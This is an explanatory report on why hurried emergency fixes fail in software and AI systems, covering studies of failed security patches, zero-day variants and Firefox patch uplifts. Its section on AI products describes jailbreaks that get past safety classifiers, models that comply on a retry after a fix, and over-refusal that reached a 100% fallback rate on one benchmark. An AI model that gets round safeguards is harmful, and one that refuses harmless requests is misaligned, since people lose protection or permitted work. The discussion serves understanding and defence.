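# Why rushed emergency fixes introduce new failures in software and AI systems

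## What is an emergency fix, and in what ways can it fail?

An emergency fix, or hotfix, is an unplanned change that developers make to software already in use to solve a problem that cannot wait for the next scheduled release. The problem may be a crash that locks customers out, or a security hole that attackers have begun to exploit. Companies that run AI models also make such changes, for instance when a trick for getting forbidden answers out of a chatbot spreads online. Developers have less time than usual to check these fixes, and some leave the original problem in place or cause a new one.

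*Hot fixing software* (Hanna, Clark and colleagues, 2025) defines a hot fix as "an unplanned improvement to a specific time-critical issue" in a system in production, meaning one that real users already depend on. The paper is the first survey of research on the subject and covers 140 articles from 1986 to 2024. The term needed defining because programmers use it in two senses. The preprint of *Hot Fixing Software* (Hanna, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that some writers mean any urgent fix, while others mean a change applied to a running program without restarting it, which the preprint proposes calling a "hot patch". *Behind the Hot Fix* (Hanna, Elliman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 24 employees of the IT company Zühlke and 136 other practitioners, and found that they also use the terminology inconsistently.

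*HotBugs.jar* (Hanna, Sarro and colleagues, 2025) turned the definition of a hot fix into search criteria for ten open-source projects. It looked for bug reports that were labelled high priority, filed within a day of a release, and resolved the same day. Two assessors confirmed 679 of the 746 matches as hot fixes. Only 14 concerned security, while 558 dealt with problems that users would not see directly, such as a broken build that stopped developers from working. These figures suggest that the well-known security emergencies are a small share of all emergency fixes, but the proportions may not hold elsewhere, because one project supplied nearly half of the cases and the same-day rule excludes every emergency that took longer to resolve.

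Developers expect a planned fix to be correct, to leave working features alone and to avoid making the code harder to maintain. In an emergency, according to the 2024 preprint, they care less about correctness under all conditions and more about how soon a plausible change can make the symptoms go away. The definition doesn't require this, though, so a complete and careful repair that a team writes in one afternoon is still an emergency fix.

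A stopgap is a temporary measure that limits harm while the cause is still unrepaired. An emergency change can also be a stopgap, because "emergency" describes when and why a team makes a change, and "stopgap" describes how much the change repairs. In *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) plan separately for emergency patching and emergency mitigation. Emergency patching installs a repair on an accelerated schedule. Emergency mitigation protects machines before a working repair exists, for example by switching off a function or cutting a machine off from the others. They advise organisations to set and enforce a date for replacing each mitigation with a permanent fix. A deadline is useful because quick changes tend to stay in place. The 2024 preprint cites a study of the Google Play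 app store in which emergency updates often became permanent.

### From report to repaired machine

A patch is a change to installed software, and several people handle it before it protects anyone. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) divides this process into six stages. Silvanovich works at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws in widely used software, and has seen many large vendors handle urgent repairs.

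| Stage | What happens | What changes in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The vendor confirms the report, ranks it and assigns it to a developer | Very fast once the vendor knows the problem is urgent |
| Patch development | Programmers write, review and commit the change | Faster, because managers can give it priority |
| Testing | Test teams, automated checks and trial users look for faults in the patched version | Hard to shorten without taking on risk |
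| Partner review | Outside firms approve the update, as phone carriers do for some mobile updates | Agreements usually allow exceptions |
| Delivery | The update reaches users' machines and installs itself | Limited by the update system, the network and the users |
| Activation | The machine switches to the new version, sometimes through a restart | Often waits until the user is willing to restart |

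Silvanovich finds that writing the code is rarely what delays an emergency fix, and that most vendors' speed depends on testing and delivery. A manager can assign the best programmer immediately, but some faults appear only in ordinary use, and a week of ordinary use can't be compressed into an hour. Many devices check for updates at fixed intervals, so a finished patch can't reach all of them until that interval has passed, and sending it to everyone at once can strain the servers.

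*Stronger with every update* (2026), by Google's Chrome security team, puts the total time for triage, fixing, testing and release at one to two days. It describes the wait for users to restart their browsers as a significant further source of risk. Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix and work out the flaw before the fix reaches everyone. The team therefore has a reason to hurry regardless of how quickly anyone writes code. Chrome is unusually well automated, and a smaller vendor might need far longer for the same steps.

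The safest ways to deliver a change are deliberately slow. In a staged rollout, a vendor releases a change to a small share of users or machines first and widens the release only if nothing breaks. If an update crashes one device in a thousand, sending it to a million devices at once crashes about a thousand of them. Sending it to 10,000 first crashes about ten, and the vendor can stop there. A staged rollout therefore tests a change as well as delivering it, so a team that skips it to save time loses both a test and a safer method of delivery. Souppaya and Scarfone still recommend a short version in emergencies, in which a few machines get the patch minutes or hours before the rest. They explain that faster deployment gives attackers less time and more testing lowers the risk of disruption, but nobody gets the full benefit of both.

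Some direct evidence suggests that teams test urgent fixes less. *Hot Fixing in the Wild* (Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues, 2026) compared urgent and ordinary bug fixes on the code-sharing site GitHub. Urgent fixes were smaller and tended to have fewer reviewers. Between 30% and 50% of them changed any test files, against about 54% of ordinary fixes. The range is wide because the study used three small language models to identify urgent fixes, and they classified different fixes as urgent. Agreement between the models and human reviewers was poor overall, at 0.37. The model behind the 30% figure matched the reviewers fully, but it identified only 37 urgent code changes, and the reviewers checked only a fifth of the issues it flagged. Urgent fixes changed test files less often whichever model was used, so the difference is believable, but its size is uncertain. An unchanged test file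 is also weak evidence of less testing, since a team may run its old tests without adding new ones.

The most important tests here are regression tests, which check, usually automatically, that existing features still work after a change. When a change breaks something that used to work, the failure is called a regression. Feature flags and rollbacks let a team act before it has tested a new repair. A feature flag is a switch, set from a server, that turns a piece of shipped code on or off. Apple used one in 2019 to disable group calls in FaceTime after a flaw had let callers eavesdrop. A rollback returns the system to an earlier version known to work. This is only possible when an earlier version is free of the fault, and old security holes are often present in earlier versions too.

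### Five ways to fail

Suppose a web shop discovers that any customer can read a stranger's invoice by changing the invoice number in the page's address. The developers want the hole closed by evening. Their fix can go wrong in five ways:

- The fault stays open: they remove the link to the invoice page, but typing the address still opens it.
- A variant still works: the new check blocks strangers who ask for invoice 1042, but "01042" brings up the same invoice.
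- Something else breaks: the check also locks out the shop's own accountants.
- A new weakness appears: to see who is asking, the new code copies every customer's password into a log that all staff can read.
- Delivery causes the damage: the code is right, but every server restarts at once to load it, and the shop goes offline.

In security, a variant is a slightly different attack or input that triggers the same underlying fault. A fix is incomplete if it misses a variant or leaves part of the original fault in place.

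All five have counterparts in the professional literature. Souppaya and Scarfone warn of patches that do not correct the vulnerability and of patches that disrupt other software. They also describe installations that change security settings without warning, creating a new problem while solving the old one. The worst delivery failure Silvanovich describes is an update that "bricks" a device, leaving it unable to work or even to receive the next update. How hard it is to recover depends heavily on the product. A user can reinstall a ruined phone app in minutes, but a bricked phone has to go back to the shop or the manufacturer.

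The five failures differ in how soon anyone notices them. Locked-out accountants complain within the hour, and everyone can see that a shop is offline. Regression tests and a staged rollout are good at catching such obvious failures. The "01042" trick and the password log cause honest customers no visible trouble, so a staged rollout can finish without complaints while both remain. Replaying the original attack does not reveal them either, because that attack now fails. Someone has to search for them, and an emergency leaves little time for that. Any count of failed fixes will therefore tend to miss failures like these, at least until an attacker or a researcher finds them.

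Researchers can count failed fixes because of two kinds of record, CVEs and postmortems. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known security vulnerabilities. When a fix leaves part of a vulnerability open, the remaining part often gets its own number, and researchers can link the two entries. A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes that follow from it. Companies choose which postmortems to publish, so the public record is incomplete.

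### What an AI developer has to patch

A chatbot has several parts that a developer can change separately. The main part is the model weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Given some text, the weights determine how probable each possible next piece of text is, and the model writes its answer by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Another part is the system prompt, which comes before the user's first message and contains the operator's standing instructions to the model in ordinary language. The operator can rewrite it in minutes without changing the weights.

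Many developers place safety classifiers around their models. These are separate, usually smaller AI systems that flag or block requests or answers they classify as harmful. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5. They screened each prompt before it reached the model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Independent testers found that the system refused some of their prompts and sent others to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Sending a flagged request to a different model is called a fallback. Users of Fable 5 can turn fallback off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or picks another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus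 5* describes much the same arrangement for another of its models.

Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes flag harmless ones. The second mistake is a false positive, and when a model or its safeguards decline many harmless requests, the result is over-refusal. On the ProgramBench benchmark, Fable 5's fallback rate reached 100%, so the test did not really measure Fable 5. Developers accept such errors because no single safeguard is reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment for policymakers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less harm.

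An emergency fix to an AI product can therefore mean retraining the weights, rewriting the system prompt, adjusting a classifier or going back to an earlier model, and each has its own side effects. The largest difference from ordinary software is in what a change does. A code patch changes a specified behaviour. When the web shop's developers add a condition to the invoice page, requests that never reach that condition run exactly the same instructions as before. Regressions still happen because people forget how parts of a program depend on each other, but a programmer can in principle trace which parts the change touches.

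A change to a model shifts the probabilities of all its answers. The probability of an answer *y* is P(*y* | *s*, *x*; *w*), where *s* is the system prompt, *x* the user's message and *w* the weights. The model uses the same *w* for every message, so retraining it to refuse one dangerous question also changes the probabilities of its answers about cooking and tax law. These changes are usually slight, but nobody can confirm that the cooking answers are unaffected by reading the weights, as one might by reading a line of code. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, training that makes a bad answer less likely makes other answers more likely, and the developer only partly controls which. Adding a sentence to the system prompt also affects every conversation the operator runs, because *s* is part of each one. Retraining a classifier leaves the model itself unchanged,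 but shifts the classifier's probability of flagging every request it sees. Rollback is the exception, since restoring the old weights, prompt and classifiers restores the old probabilities, along with any faults they had.

This makes a fix to a model harder to test. If the shop's developers request invoice 1042 as a stranger and the program refuses, it will refuse the same request tomorrow, but a model may refuse a jailbreak once and comply on the next attempt. Suppose a team tries the jailbreak 300 times after its fix and sees no failures. By a standard statistical rule (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries), the team can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below 1%. At a rate just under that limit, nearly 10,000 of a million attempts would still succeed. The limit also applies only if attackers keep using the wording the team tested, and they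 have good reason to change it.

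## How often do bug fixes and security patches fail?

Published estimates of the share of software fixes that fail range from about 3% to 24%. Nearly all of these estimates cover fixes in general, whether urgent or not, so they provide a baseline for judging rushed ones.

Most of the evidence comes from the change histories of open-source projects. Programmers record each change as a commit, with a date, an author and a short message. When a fix fails, somebody usually commits a second change later to finish or undo it. Researchers look for these second changes and decide which ones indicate that the first fix failed.

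### Bug fixes in operating systems

The highest figures come from operating systems. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The share was 39% for concurrency bugs, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. Such a bug may appear only when two events happen within a fraction of a second of each other, so a developer who no longer sees it can't be sure it is fixed.

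Yin and colleagues also found that 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never edited the files before. They conclude that the people who write and review bad fixes often know too little about the code. That is plausible, but the 27% is hard to interpret without the same figure for correct fixes. If newcomers to a file also wrote 27% of those, inexperience would not explain the bad ones. The data are also old. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), a study of the Linux kernel, calls 2011 data on incomplete Linux fixes outdated.

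The repair of a bad fix sometimes fails too. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, collected 1,579 regressions in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and 1,542 commits that repaired regressions. Sixty commits, equal to about 4% of the repairs, fixed one regression and caused another. In one case, a fix for a crash involving Intel graphics chips stopped the kernel from detecting the size of a memory table on another Intel chip. The fix for that caused a third regression, and the whole sequence took 290 days to resolve. The driver's main developer, Daniel Vetter, wrote that he would like to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

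Only 8.4% of the regressions belonged to chains like this one, but in one kernel version chains took up 43.6% of all the time spent fixing regressions. The 4% is much lower than Yin and colleagues' figures partly because it covers only one kind of failure. It would not include a repair that left half of the original regression in place, or one that caused damage nobody reported as a regression.

### Security patches

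CVE numbers make security patches easier to track than other fixes. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) studied more than 4,000 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They searched each project's history for later commits whose messages mentioned the CVE number or the identifier of the original fix. This search, together with the links in the public database, showed that 22% of the vulnerabilities had more than one fixing commit.

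Li and Paxson set aside 242 vulnerabilities whose commits all came within 24 hours, assuming the developers had split one fix into pieces. They then examined by hand a random sample of 50 from the remaining 440. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced a new error in 17, with four cases counted in both. At that rate, about 7% of fixes in the whole collection would be incomplete and 5% would introduce new errors. Allowing for the overlap, roughly 11% would fail in at least one way.

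Because the sample included only 50 cases, the true share of incomplete fixes could be anywhere between about 5% and 9%. The 24-hour rule may matter more for emergency fixes, since the 11% leaves out a bad patch that a team rushes out in the morning and corrects by evening. If all 242 excluded cases had been failures, the total would be 19%.

Newer data suggest that some quick follow-up patches do correct failed fixes. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, searched the US National Vulnerability Database, which supplements the CVE catalogue with details such as links to patches. Of 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches, 1,646 had more than one patch, and three researchers classified them all by hand. They judged the first fix incomplete in 641 cases and found 119 in which a fix had introduced a new bug. Of the 518 incomplete fixes for which the paper gives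 the time between first and last patch, 65% had their last patch less than a day after the first. Li and Paxson's rule would have excluded these quick corrections as harmless.

One of the incomplete fixes concerned a Linux file system that accepted a dangerously large number from a file. The first patch rejected any number above a maximum, but the program stored the number in a form that could turn very large values negative, which let them pass the check. The developers corrected this 18 days later. In another case, a Linux developer added a check on the names of network devices but misunderstood what the checking function returned, so the patched kernel rejected most valid names.

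#### When several patches are normal

More than half of the 1,646 cases involved no failure of this kind. In 830 of them, developers had patched the same flaw in several projects or in several branches (versions of a program maintained side by side). Separately, 128 included extra commits for documentation or similar material, and 16 consisted of a stopgap followed by the proper repair. Some cases fall into more than one category. *COMPASS* (2026), which describes a tool for working out how the patches for one vulnerability relate to each other, also notes that some are equivalent fixes for different lines of development.

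Patch counts alone can therefore be badly misleading about how often fixes fail. The image-editing program ImageMagick had one multi-patch fix for every 3.2 vulnerability fixes, while Linux had one for every 17.8. Qi and colleagues attribute this more than fivefold gap mainly to ImageMagick's practice of maintaining several versions at once rather than to developer error.

*Beyond a Single Commit* (2026) used an automated tool to find 3,269 vulnerability patches and reports that 756 (23%) spanned several commits. About 48% of the multi-commit patches were complete within a week and 81% within a month. These figures are useful to someone who has installed only the first commit and may still be exposed, but they don't show how many of the first commits were mistakes. Extrapolating from Li and Paxson's sample suggests that about half of all their multi-patch cases involved a faulty fix. In Qi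 and colleagues' records, the share was at most 46%.

#### Follow-up patches that nobody announces

Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, checked 8,100 published patches for later commits that changed the same lines of the same function again, rather than relying on commit messages to find failures. After reviewing the results by hand, they counted 476 patches (5.9%) as unreliable. Some of the later commits only tidied the code or fixed compilation errors. For 239 of the patches, about 3% of the total, the follow-up served a security purpose.

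The method misses many failures. Woo and colleagues first studied 236 pairs of patches in which the second openly corrected the first, and only 72% of the second patches changed the same lines again. The other 28% made the correction elsewhere, where this search would not find it. The count of 476 also excludes failures that vendors had already announced.

The rate varied greatly with the software and the type of flaw. Linux, ImageMagick and the remote-access program rdesktop together accounted for 70% of the unreliable patches. Of 1,034 patches for cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people view, only five were unreliable. Woo and colleagues point out that the fixes for this flaw are well known, whereas memory-handling errors often take several attempts to fix.

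Public vulnerability databases listed only about 15% of the follow-up patches. A company that copies open-source code into its own product and applies the listed patch may therefore wrongly believe that it has fully fixed the vulnerability. Woo and colleagues found 302 pieces of incompletely patched code in the latest versions of 95 popular projects.

### Repaired flaws that attackers use again

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch is publicly available. Stone (2022), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, reviewed the 18 zero-days disclosed in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of the 18 were variants of zero-days from 2021. One of them, on the iPhone, resembled the Linux file-system case. The earlier patch had set a maximum size but no minimum.

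The share for the whole year was somewhat lower. Google (2023) found that 17 of the 41 zero-days detected in 2022, or 41%, were variants of publicly reported vulnerabilities. In 2020, the share was 6 of 24, or 25%, according to Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021). Google suggests that the share may have risen because defenders became better at recognising variants or at detecting attacks that use them, because attackers are using more of them, or because vendors are fixing flaws less thoroughly. With numbers this small, the difference could also be due to chance. Google's latest annual review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), counts 90 zero-days in 2025 but gives no share of variants, so it can't show whether the rise continued.

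These percentages are shares of successful attacks, not failure rates for patches. The other studies start with fixes and track how many later fail. Suppose vendors repaired 1,000 flaws in half a year and attackers got around nine of the repairs. Fewer than 1% of the repairs would have failed in this way, yet those nine could make up half of the 18 zero-days.

A variant isn't always evidence of a bad fix either. MIT Technology Review's *Google says it's too easy for hackers to find new security flaws* (2021) reported that only three of the six variants in 2020 followed from incomplete patches. Stone describes a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, that developers had repaired completely in 2013. Three years later, other developers reintroduced it while reorganising the code, and it stayed there until attackers used it. A regression test for the old flaw might have caught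 its return.

The variant counts show that incomplete fixes matter more than their frequency suggests. An attacker who already understands a flaw needs less work to get around a partial fix than to find a new flaw. Stone reports that in several of the 2022 cases, the vendor had blocked the route used in the known attack but left the underlying fault in place.

### Why the rates differ

The studies use the same words for different things. Google calls a patch complete only if it is both "correct", meaning that it fully stops exploitation of the flaw, and "comprehensive", meaning that it covers every place and variant that needs it. By that standard, a patch that repairs one function but misses an identical fault in another is incomplete. Qi and colleagues would instead classify that patch as one step in a fix for several locations. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete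 Security Bug Fixes* uses "incomplete fix" both for any fix that took several patches and for one type within that group.

All of the studies count only the failures that somebody noticed. In Woo and colleagues' data, half of the follow-up patches came more than 64 days after the original. For the incomplete fixes in Li and Paxson's sample, the median wait was about six months. Recent fixes look better than they are because their faults have had less time to surface. Popular projects may look worse than obscure ones because more people examine their code. In Woo and colleagues' study, someone other than the original author wrote over half of the follow-up patches, so a project with a single developer could have many bad fixes but few recorded ones.

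Software can't yet replace this waiting. Qi and colleagues trained seven vulnerability-detection models and tested whether they could distinguish partly repaired code from fully repaired code. All seven were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers left out large language models, whose training data might have included the answers, so the test doesn't show what current AI systems could do.

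Record-keeping also affects the numbers. Li and Paxson found multiple commits for 11.5% of vulnerabilities when they used only the links in the National Vulnerability Database, and for 22% when they also searched the projects' own histories. Qi and colleagues relied on the database links, which helps explain why the failures they found amount to only about 3% of the vulnerabilities they collected. They describe a maintainer who declined to correct a wrong link in one entry, saying, "I only care about fixing problems, I don't care much about the bookkeeping."

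They also found no CVE issued after 2020 in which the first patch had created a new vulnerability. Developers are unlikely to have suddenly stopped making this mistake. The change coincided with a stronger emphasis on the rules for assigning new CVE numbers, and a new vulnerability with its own number no longer shows up as a second patch for the old one. In the earlier cases, nearly all the developers responsible were founders or other experienced members of their projects, so inexperience is a poor general explanation. This is consistent with Yin and colleagues' findings, because a veteran of a project can still be new to a particular file.

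Tracing a bug back to the change that caused it is another source of error. The standard method is called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It takes the lines that a fix changed, finds the commit that last altered them and identifies that commit as the cause of the bug. Xiao and colleagues used SZZ where bug reports did not name the cause. Rodríguez-Pérez, Robles and colleagues, in *How Bugs Are Born*, traced 116 bugs by hand in two open-source projects and compared their answers with those of four versions of SZZ. The share of true positives never exceeded 63%. The F-score, which combines the share of identified commits that had caused bugs with the share of bug-causing commits that the method found, ranged from 0.44 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

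Some of the bugs were not introduced by any commit. For example, the search engine ElasticSearch could no longer download certain add-ons from GitHub after GitHub changed its interface. ElasticSearch's developers had written the affected code about seven months earlier, and it was correct at the time. SZZ would identify the commit containing that code as the source of the bug. If that commit was a bug fix, a researcher would record a good fix as a failed one.

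### What range the studies support

The main results below are shares of all the fixes or vulnerabilities examined. The combined figure for Li and Paxson, and the percentages for Xiao and Qi and their colleagues, are calculated from the published counts.

| Study | What the researchers examined | What counted as failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Post-release bug fixes in four operating systems | An incorrect fix that affected users | 14.8% to 24.4% |
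| Li and Paxson | Fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities | An incomplete or harmful fix with follow-up work beyond the first day | About 11% |
| Woo and colleagues | 8,100 published security patches | A later commit that reworked the same lines | 5.9%, or 3% for security reasons only |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,542 commits that fixed Linux regressions | A fix that caused another reported regression | About 4% |
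| Qi and colleagues | 25,113 vulnerabilities | A database entry listing patches that correct a faulty fix | About 3% |

Most of the known errors make these rates too low, so the low figures are better read as minimums. For open-source security patches, a failure rate of around one in ten is a reasonable estimate, because Li and Paxson searched beyond the database and checked a sample by hand. For operating system bugs, between one in seven and one in four is defensible, though the data are 15 years old. No single percentage describes software fixes in general, and a quoted rate means little without the kind of software, the definition of failure and the time allowed for failures to appear. None of these five rates separates urgent fixes from ordinary ones.

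## Does urgency itself make fixes worse?

Urgent fixes could fail more often than ordinary ones even if haste did no harm. The bugs that cause emergencies tend to be severe, and they often sit in complicated code where any repair is risky. People also watch emergency fixes closely after release, so they are more likely to notice failures. A researcher who compares only failure rates would wrongly attribute these effects to haste.

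A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose fixes for hard bugs fail 20% of the time and fixes for easy bugs 5%, however long the developers take. If 60% of urgent bugs are hard but only 20% of ordinary ones are, urgent fixes fail 14% of the time and ordinary fixes 8%. Now suppose people notice 90% of the failures among urgent fixes but only 60% among ordinary ones. The recorded failure rates are then 12.6% and 4.8%, so urgent fixes appear to fail more than two and a half times as often, even though speed made no difference.

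Statisticians call this confounding, and it can also hide a real harm. If managers let only the safest patches skip the queue, hurried patches will look better than they would otherwise. The same happens when researchers count a fix as urgent only if developers finished it the same day, because those fixes tend to be for easy bugs.

### Firefox patches that skip the queue

The most detailed evidence comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) studies a period when new Firefox code normally spent six weeks in each of three test versions before going to everyone in Release. Developers did most of their work in the first version, Nightly. Mozilla's developers and contributors then tested the code in Aurora, and selected outside users tried it in Beta. Mozilla could "uplift" an urgent patch straight from Nightly into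 a later version, but the patch lost six weeks of testing for each version it skipped.

A patch goes through normal code review and into Nightly before a release manager, who was not one of its reviewers, decides whether to uplift it. Developers therefore don't necessarily write uplifted patches in a hurry, and some uplifts add features rather than fix anything. This means the research is mainly about shortened testing and less about programmers rushing.

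The data include 7,267 uplift requests from September 2014 to August 2016. *An Empirical Study of Patch Uplift in Rapid Release Development Pipelines*, by Castelluccio, An and Khomh, later extended the analysis to uplifts that did not solve the original problem.

| Version | Uplift requests | Patches that caused a regression | Uplifts that needed further work | Uplifts that had no effect on the problem | Median lines changed, faulty and clean patches |
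|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 4,368 | 8.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 155 and 34 |
| Beta | 2,614 | 8.3% | 4.3% | 0.9% | 141 and 32 |
| Release | 285 | 7.9% | 5.6% | 2.5% | 108 and 27 |

About 8% of uplifted patches caused a regression. Neither paper gives a matching rate for patches released on the normal schedule, so the 8% doesn't establish whether uplifting is riskier. The figure is also uncertain. The researchers used SZZ, the error-prone tracing method, to identify the patches responsible. In their random sample of 459 Beta issues, 132 (29%) had caused a fault. An issue can contain several patches, which would make the rate per issue higher than the rate per patch, but that would explain the whole gap only if a typical issue contained about four patches.

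The one comparison with ordinary patches favours the uplifted ones, but it is too uneven to show that they are of better quality. Of 4,958 uplifted issues, 196 (4%) needed further work, whereas two earlier studies found that 23.8% and 32.8% of Mozilla issues in general took more than one patch. Castelluccio and colleagues infer better quality from these figures, but the earlier studies covered other periods, and several patches for one issue can be normal practice. The uplift count also excludes issues that developers reopened before the uplift, when testing in Nightly may already have exposed a bad first attempt. When developers uplifted a second patch for the same issue, the researchers counted it only if at least three days had passed.

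Patches that went straight to Release lost the most testing time but caused slightly fewer regressions than other uplifts. This doesn't rule out lost testing time as the main cause of regressions, because Mozilla also applies its strictest rules to Release, and the two effects may cancel out. Uplifts that had no effect were more common in Release, although there were only about seven (2.5% of 285). The bugs behind these uplifts were often hard as well as urgent, since the researchers found that developers could not easily reproduce them and had to try tentative repairs.

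#### Which uplifts went wrong

The researchers compared faulty and clean uplifts on 22 measures. Size was the only measure with a large effect, and the only one that differed significantly in all three versions. On the scale they used, a large effect means that a randomly chosen faulty uplift would be bigger than a randomly chosen clean one at least 74% of the time, ignoring ties. Bigger patches have more lines that could contain a mistake, so their code may be no worse line for line.

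In Aurora and Beta, faulty uplifts also tended to touch more complex code and to come from more experienced developers, though these effects were small. The median developer behind a faulty Aurora uplift had made 28.5 earlier commits, compared with 10 for a clean one. Release managers guessed that experienced people get the harder tasks, and one said, "if you call in the big guns, then it's a warning sign". Castelluccio and colleagues add that managers may overlook risks in patches from developers they trust. It would be a mistake to conclude from these numbers that experience causes regressions, and a raw comparison of urgent and ordinary fixes could mislead in the same way.

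Four of the 22 measures concerned time: how long the review took, how long the patch had been in Nightly before the uplift request, how quickly the release manager decided, and how many days remained before the next release. These measures are the closest the Mozilla data come to a direct test of haste. The researchers expected that regressions might be more common with little time in Nightly, a quick decision, a close release date, or a long review, which can be a sign of a difficult patch. None of the four measures differed significantly between faulty and clean uplifts in any version.

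The test was weak, however. It compared uplifts only with other uplifts, and a review that took a week may have involved ten minutes of attention. Quick decisions also went to the easier cases. Managers approved successful Release requests in a median of about half an hour, while rejections took about three days. They said they wait before rejecting a patch in case they learn something new. If fast approvals mostly went to safe patches, any harm from deciding fast would be hard to see.

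There is weak evidence that urgency contributed to the worst failures. On Beta, 37.5% of the faulty uplifts that the researchers examined caused a problem more severe than the one they were meant to fix. These uplifts tended to come closer to the release date and after shorter reviews, but the tendency was not statistically significant. Release managers thought people might have rushed them under pressure. No faulty Release uplift caused a worse problem than it fixed, but there were at most 17 of them, so a true rate of one in six would still be compatible with seeing none.

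#### What more testing might have caught

Castelluccio and colleagues also estimated how many of the regressions that reached users were possibly preventable. They counted a regression if people other than the original reporter could reproduce it and it had appeared either in a widely used part of the browser or in the automatic reports that browsers send to Mozilla. Of the 67 Beta regressions they could classify, 20 (30%) met both conditions, as did 3 of 12 in Release. They judged that more testing could hardly have prevented about half of the regressions in each version.

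If the 30% held for all Beta regressions, catching every preventable one would have lowered the rate from 8.3% to about 6%. This is a rough estimate, because it depends on the researchers' judgement of what testers would have found in the missing weeks of testing. It suggests that shorter testing accounts for some of the failures, but not most of them.

The three release managers the researchers interviewed were at first surprised that patches for crashes and security holes often caused regressions, then suggested that urgency might lower the quality of those patches. They said that for very urgent issues they often ask developers for a workaround or a partial fix, because a smaller change carries less risk, and leave the complete repair to a later version. Some of the incomplete fixes in the data are therefore deliberate stopgaps. In its *Patch uplifting rules*, Mozilla encourages developers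 to mark risky patches so that someone checks them.

### Smaller changes and lighter checks

On GitHub, urgent fixes changed test files less often than ordinary ones and tended to have fewer reviewers. Some of that difference arises because Hanna and colleagues counted a fix as urgent only if it was proposed within 12 hours of the bug report and closed within another 24. Large changes that needed several rounds of review would rarely qualify, however urgent they were.

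Urgent fixes changed an average of 4 to 16 files, depending on which language model identified them, compared with about 28 for ordinary fixes. Since size was the best predictor of regressions at Mozilla, urgency may lower the risk of regressions by keeping patches small but raise it by cutting tests. Projects accepted 59% to 70% of the urgent fixes and about 45% of the ordinary ones. Reviewers may have been less strict with urgent fixes, or those fixes may have been more necessary. The researchers did not track which fixes later failed, and left the recurrence of defects to future work.

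A short repair time is poor evidence of haste, because a team with a practised routine can work quickly without skipping checks, and a team that has never rehearsed may be both slow and careless. Hanna and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that employees of the IT company Zühlke reported resolving emergencies in hours on average, while people at other companies reported days. They attribute the difference to Zühlke's emphasis on agile methods, in which teams work in short cycles and release often. Tools may matter as well. In the questionnaire, 56.7% of respondents said that automated tools existed for deploying hot fixes, but only 25% knew of any that helped to write them.

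HotBugs.jar shows that many emergency fixes are ordinary. Of its 679 confirmed cases, 375 were faults in the program code, 96 were configuration errors and 73 concerned the tests. After some argument, the two assessors also accepted missing packages and licensing problems, because these could delay a release or create legal trouble. Many of these faults are probably easy to repair, as we would expect from the same-day rule.

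Hanna and colleagues could rebuild and rerun only 110 of the 679 cases, or 16%. Each case needed a test that failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code. They excluded 321 fixes that were not written in Java, mostly from a single project, and 141 that had no tests. In another 27 cases, the tests passed even on the faulty version. These gaps make it hard to check old emergency fixes, since a researcher who can't run the code before and after a change has to judge the repair by reading it. They do not prove that hurried developers neglected testing, because there is no comparable count for ordinary fixes.

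### Quick fixes that users welcomed

Several studies have found no harm from fast fixes, or even some benefit. In their review of the field, Hanna and colleagues describe work by Hassan and others on emergency updates in the Google Play store, meaning updates that developers published shortly after the previous one. These updates drew a lower share of negative reviews, and most of them corrected simple mistakes. Shen and others studied ratings in the same store and concluded that hot fixes do not hurt an app as long as they only repair bugs.

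Users' ratings are a limited measure of whether a fix worked. An emergency update usually follows a version that annoyed people, so even a mediocre repair may look good by comparison. Users also can't see a security hole that a fix left open. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that quick repairs usually make things worse in ways users notice.

Illes-Seifert and another researcher studied defects in source files, treating the first 5% of the time between two releases as the hot fix phase. They found that files changed in this phase did not go on to have more defects, even though such changes usually get too little testing. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of urgency, because not every change made just after a release is an emergency fix.

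The evidence on games is harder to interpret. Lin and others studied the 50 most popular games on Steam, an online game store. They counted an update as urgent if developers called it a hot fix or released it off schedule to repair a critical bug. About 80% of the games had at least one urgent update, and games that updated frequently had a higher proportion of urgent updates. Frequent updates may let more bugs through, but studios that release often may also find it easier to release another fix. At Facebook and the financial company OANDA, Savor and others found that increasing the number of deployments did not increase the number of hot fixes.

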